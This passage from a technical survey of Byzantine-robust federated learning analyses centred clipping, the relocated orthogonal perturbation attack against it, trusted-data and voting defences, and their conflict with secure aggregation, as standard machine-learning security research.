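Norm clipping limits the length of each update. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2021 together with client momentum, limits its distance from a reference point v:

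$$v\;\leftarrow\;v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u_i-v\|}\right).$$

The server starts with v equal to the previous round's aggregate and usually applies the formula once. An update within distance τ of v has its full influence, while a more distant one moves v in its own direction only as far as an update at distance τ would, so no update is discarded entirely. Computation grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates.

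Karimireddy and colleagues' proof covers cases where up to 10% of clients are hostile. At 10%, the bound on the squared error after many repetitions is 400ρ², where ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 20ρ, which is worse than choosing an honest client at random. They did not try to optimise the constants.

Their experiments went well beyond the range covered by the proof. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 11 were hostile in the inner product manipulation attack and five in the other attacks. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. Against ALIE and inner product manipulation, it performed nearly as well as training without an attack.

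Özfatura and colleagues, who set out to break centred clipping, confirmed this. With five hostile clients and β = 0.99, it still reached 84.6% accuracy under ALIE and 85.8% under inner product manipulation.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* points out that setting τ requires knowledge of the noise, which the server may lack. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that accuracy was stable for τ between 0.1 and 1,000, but only tested this without momentum and on identically distributed data. On CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among clients, with β = 0.99, Özfatura and colleagues found that training with τ = 0.1 failed even when every client was honest.

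### An attack on the reference point

Attackers can work out the reference point that centred clipping uses, which is the previous aggregate v. The server sends the global model to all clients, so they can divide the model's last change by the learning rate to get v. Earlier attacks added their perturbation to the current honest mean, which can be far from v, so the server clipped them. To avoid this clipping, Özfatura and colleagues add the perturbation to v instead.

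Their relocated orthogonal perturbation attack (ROP) first forms a target vector, 90% from v and 10% from the current honest mean. It then takes a vector of ones, removes its component along the target, and rescales the rest to length 1. Every hostile client sends v plus this perturbation.

In a large network, removing one direction from the all-ones vector usually changes it very little. The server subtracts the aggregate from the model, so ROP pushes nearly every parameter down by the same small amount each round. Like PoisonedFL, it therefore keeps pushing in nearly the same direction across rounds, but it has no explicit rule for doing so.

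The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under ROP, with τ = 1 and the same set-up as the earlier ALIE table.

| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.99, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Geometric median | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 32.5 |
| Centred clipping | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 26.4 |

Without momentum, a single hostile client among 25 reduced centred clipping to 60.4% accuracy, while the geometric median kept 81.2% and the trimmed mean 83.2%. With momentum at β = 0.9, centred clipping kept 85.4% against one hostile client. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest mean. In a test with β = 0.9, a version of the attack that used only v left centred clipping at 40% accuracy, compared with 46% for the standard version.

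A rough calculation suggests why clipping fails. Suppose 20 honest updates have noise of length N, much larger than τ, and five hostile clients push v in one fixed direction with the full strength τ. The server clips the honest updates as well, and most of what remains of them is noise that cancels. If v is already a distance D from the honest mean, only a fraction D/√(D² + N²) of each clipped honest update pulls it back. The two sides balance when

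$$20\,\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+N^2}}=5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{N}{\sqrt{15}}\approx0.26\,N.$$

For N = 10 and τ = 1, the hostile clients can move v by only 0.2 per round, but the displacement grows to 2.6 because each round starts from the corrupted result of the last. The formula for the final displacement does not contain the radius τ, so a smaller radius slows the attack without weakening its final effect. This is consistent with the experiments, where accuracy without momentum was 22.8% with τ = 1 and 20.3% with τ = 0.1. Momentum helps because it reduces N.

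The calculation concerns only the aggregate, so this displacement does not require a second minimum or saddle point. How much it harms the model still depends on the loss.

Checking the angles of the updates would not have exposed the attack either. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the cosine similarity with v averaged 0.77 for the hostile updates and 0.2 for the honest mean, so an angle filter centred on v would have been more likely to accept updates from hostile clients than from honest ones.

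Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping as a repair. The server sorts the clients by their cosine similarity to v, divides them into clusters and forms small buckets with one client from each cluster. It then clips the bucket averages one after another, moving the reference point each time. Hostile clients that send similar updates tend to land in the same cluster, so they end up in different buckets, and they cannot predict the reference point the server will use for each bucket.

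On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, the repaired method was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. A version that clips twice resisted ROP at every momentum setting, but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can fail when hostile clients fall into several clusters, as may happen under ALIE. They claim complete robustness against ROP, but did not test an attack designed for the new method. An attacker designing one would still know the first reference point, because the server starts from v.

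### Trusted data at the server

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, takes its reference from outside the client population. The server trains on a small clean dataset to obtain its own update u₀, then gives client i the weight

$$s_i=\max\{0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\}.$$

It rescales every client's update to the length of u₀ and takes the weighted average. A client therefore gains no influence by sending a very large update, and an update pointing in the opposite direction to u₀ gets zero weight. Even a hostile majority of clients cannot change u₀ directly.

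Noise makes it harder to distinguish honest clients from hostile ones by their weights. Suppose each update, including the server's update u₀, consists of a shared signal of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. The cosine similarity between an honest update and u₀ is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A hostile client can match that similarity, and so receive the same weight, while devoting 99% of its squared length to a harmful direction. If 20% of clients do this together, their combined push in that direction is 0.20 times the length of u₀, while the honest clients' combined signal is 0.25 times that length. This may be how PoisonedFL's fake clients obtained about the same weight as honest ones.

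Bias in the server's dataset can also give hostile updates weight. Suppose the honest clients send (1, 1) and the hostile ones send (1, −1). If the server's data are representative, u₀ points along (1, 1), and the hostile updates get weight 0. If the server has no examples that affect the second parameter, u₀ points along (1, 0), and both groups' updates get weight 0.71. With eight honest clients and two hostile ones, the hostile updates then cut progress on the second parameter by 40%. In this case, an honest client whose data affect only the second parameter sends (0, 1) and gets weight 0.

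The server also has to obtain the dataset. Özfatura and colleagues object that privacy may rule this out in most federated applications. Medical or typing data, for example, may be federated because nobody can collect them centrally.

FoundationFL (2025) has the server add synthetic updates to those it receives, and the benefit depends on how the server chooses which updates to imitate. With 20 hostile clients among 100, adding 50 synthetic updates that resemble honest ones would reduce the hostile share to 13%. If an attacker tricked the server into imitating a hostile update, the share would instead rise to 47%.

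FedLAW (2026) learns how much weight to give each client. Harm can change these weights only if it affects the objective the server uses to learn them, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact could keep its influence.

EnCAgg, the 2026 paper that describes FedIMP, relies on clustering, which can separate hostile updates from honest ones when the two lie apart. But uneven data can split honest clients into several clusters, and XFED got past clipped clustering by sending updates that were not outliers.

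### Votes and lists of models

A server can certify individual predictions instead of guaranteeing one good model. FLCert, one of the defences that PoisonedFL defeated, does this by taking a vote among models from separate groups of clients. If the groups do not overlap, each hostile client can corrupt at most one model. Suppose eight of ten models classify an image as "cat" and two as "dog". Two hostile clients could change two votes, leaving "cat" ahead by six to four, while three could force a tie. In general, f hostile clients cannot change the winner if its lead is greater than 2f.

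This guarantee requires no assumptions about the loss, the noise, the dimension or differences between clients' data. It also covers backdoors, because it applies to the prediction on a particular input, whatever the attacker's target. But it fails when every group contains a hostile client. Splitting the 1,440 clients in the PoisonedFL experiments into ten groups would put 144 in each, about 24 of them fake. All ten models could be corrupt, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. To withstand 240 hostile clients, the server would need at least 481 groups, even for a unanimous vote. Each group would have about three clients, too few to train a good model on most tasks.

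LiD-FL (2025) weakens the guarantee differently, by having the server keep a list of models, at least one of which should be sound. A list makes sense when honest clients are a minority. If 30 of 100 clients are honest, the other 70 could form two more groups of 30, each acting consistently as if its own data were the true data. No aggregation rule can identify the honest group from the updates alone, but a list of three models can include that group's model.

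Someone still has to choose a model from the list. Trusted test data could rule out a model with poor accuracy, but would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test. Both approaches avoid the question that ordinary robust rules fail to answer, but one requires smaller training groups and the other postpones the server's choice.

### Lessons for design and testing

A limit on distance protects the model only if it also limits the harm that builds up over time. ROP stayed within the clipping radius in every round, but over successive rounds it moved the aggregate much farther than one round's limit. SafeguardSGD addresses this accumulation directly by keeping running sums, though it can also flag honest clients with unusual data. Testing each update on validation data is not enough, since Krum still had high error rates with the ERR and LFR filters.

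A defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, because its designers could prepare for older attacks. Centred clipping with strong momentum looked almost immune to ALIE and inner product manipulation, with accuracies of about 85%. ROP, which uses the same share of hostile clients but targets the reference point used for clipping, reduced accuracy to 49%.

Every evaluation should report accuracy without an attack, on both uneven and uniform data. Otherwise, a rule that blocks learning can look robust because no attack reduces its accuracy much further. Centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and strong momentum blocked learning in this way on uneven CIFAR-10 data, as did Krum with 1,000 honest clients.

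Defences need to be tested against backdoors separately. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem, and the tests of ROP and sequential centred clipping cover only untargeted attacks. The backdoor of Yang and colleagues got past MDAM despite its use of client momentum. Momentum reduces noise, which makes a bias harder to hide, but it does not give honest clients any examples of the attacker's trigger.

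The server also has to choose how many hostile clients its rule should tolerate. Chen, Zhang and Huang's 2025 results showed that setting this number too low can make training diverge, while setting it too high reduces accuracy, especially on uneven data. Mixing complicates the choice because it can increase the proportion of the rule's inputs that are contaminated. In their test, four of 16 clients were hostile. Pairing the clients would leave eight averages, up to four of them contaminated, and no robust rule can guarantee a good result when half its inputs are hostile.

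### The conflict with secure aggregation

Most of these defences, like Krum and the median, need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. In a common version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 12. A sends 2 + 40 + 7 = 49, B sends 5 − 40 + 12 = −23, and C sends −1 − 7 − 12 = −20. The server adds these to get the correct total, 6, without learning any of the three original values.

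The same masks also hide attacks. If C sends a million more than it should, the server gets an absurd total but cannot trace it to C. Nearest neighbour mixing, FLTrust and sequential centred clipping all need distances or angles that the server cannot compute from masked values. Clients can still use momentum, because they compute it themselves, but it does not protect against an enormous vector if the server can only average.

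Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, because a single step needs only the sum of the clipped differences between the clients' updates and a reference vector v. Each client knows v, so it can clip its own difference before masking it. But a hostile client can skip the clipping, so the protocol must also make clients prove that their masked differences are short enough, without revealing them.

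Grouping clients offers a partial compromise between privacy and robustness. With bucketing, the clients in each bucket can mask their individual updates from the server, which applies a median to the bucket averages. Larger buckets give more privacy, but each hostile client spoils more honest updates. Voting schemes such as FLCert can use secure aggregation within each group without weakening the certificate, which already holds even if one hostile client completely controls its group's model.
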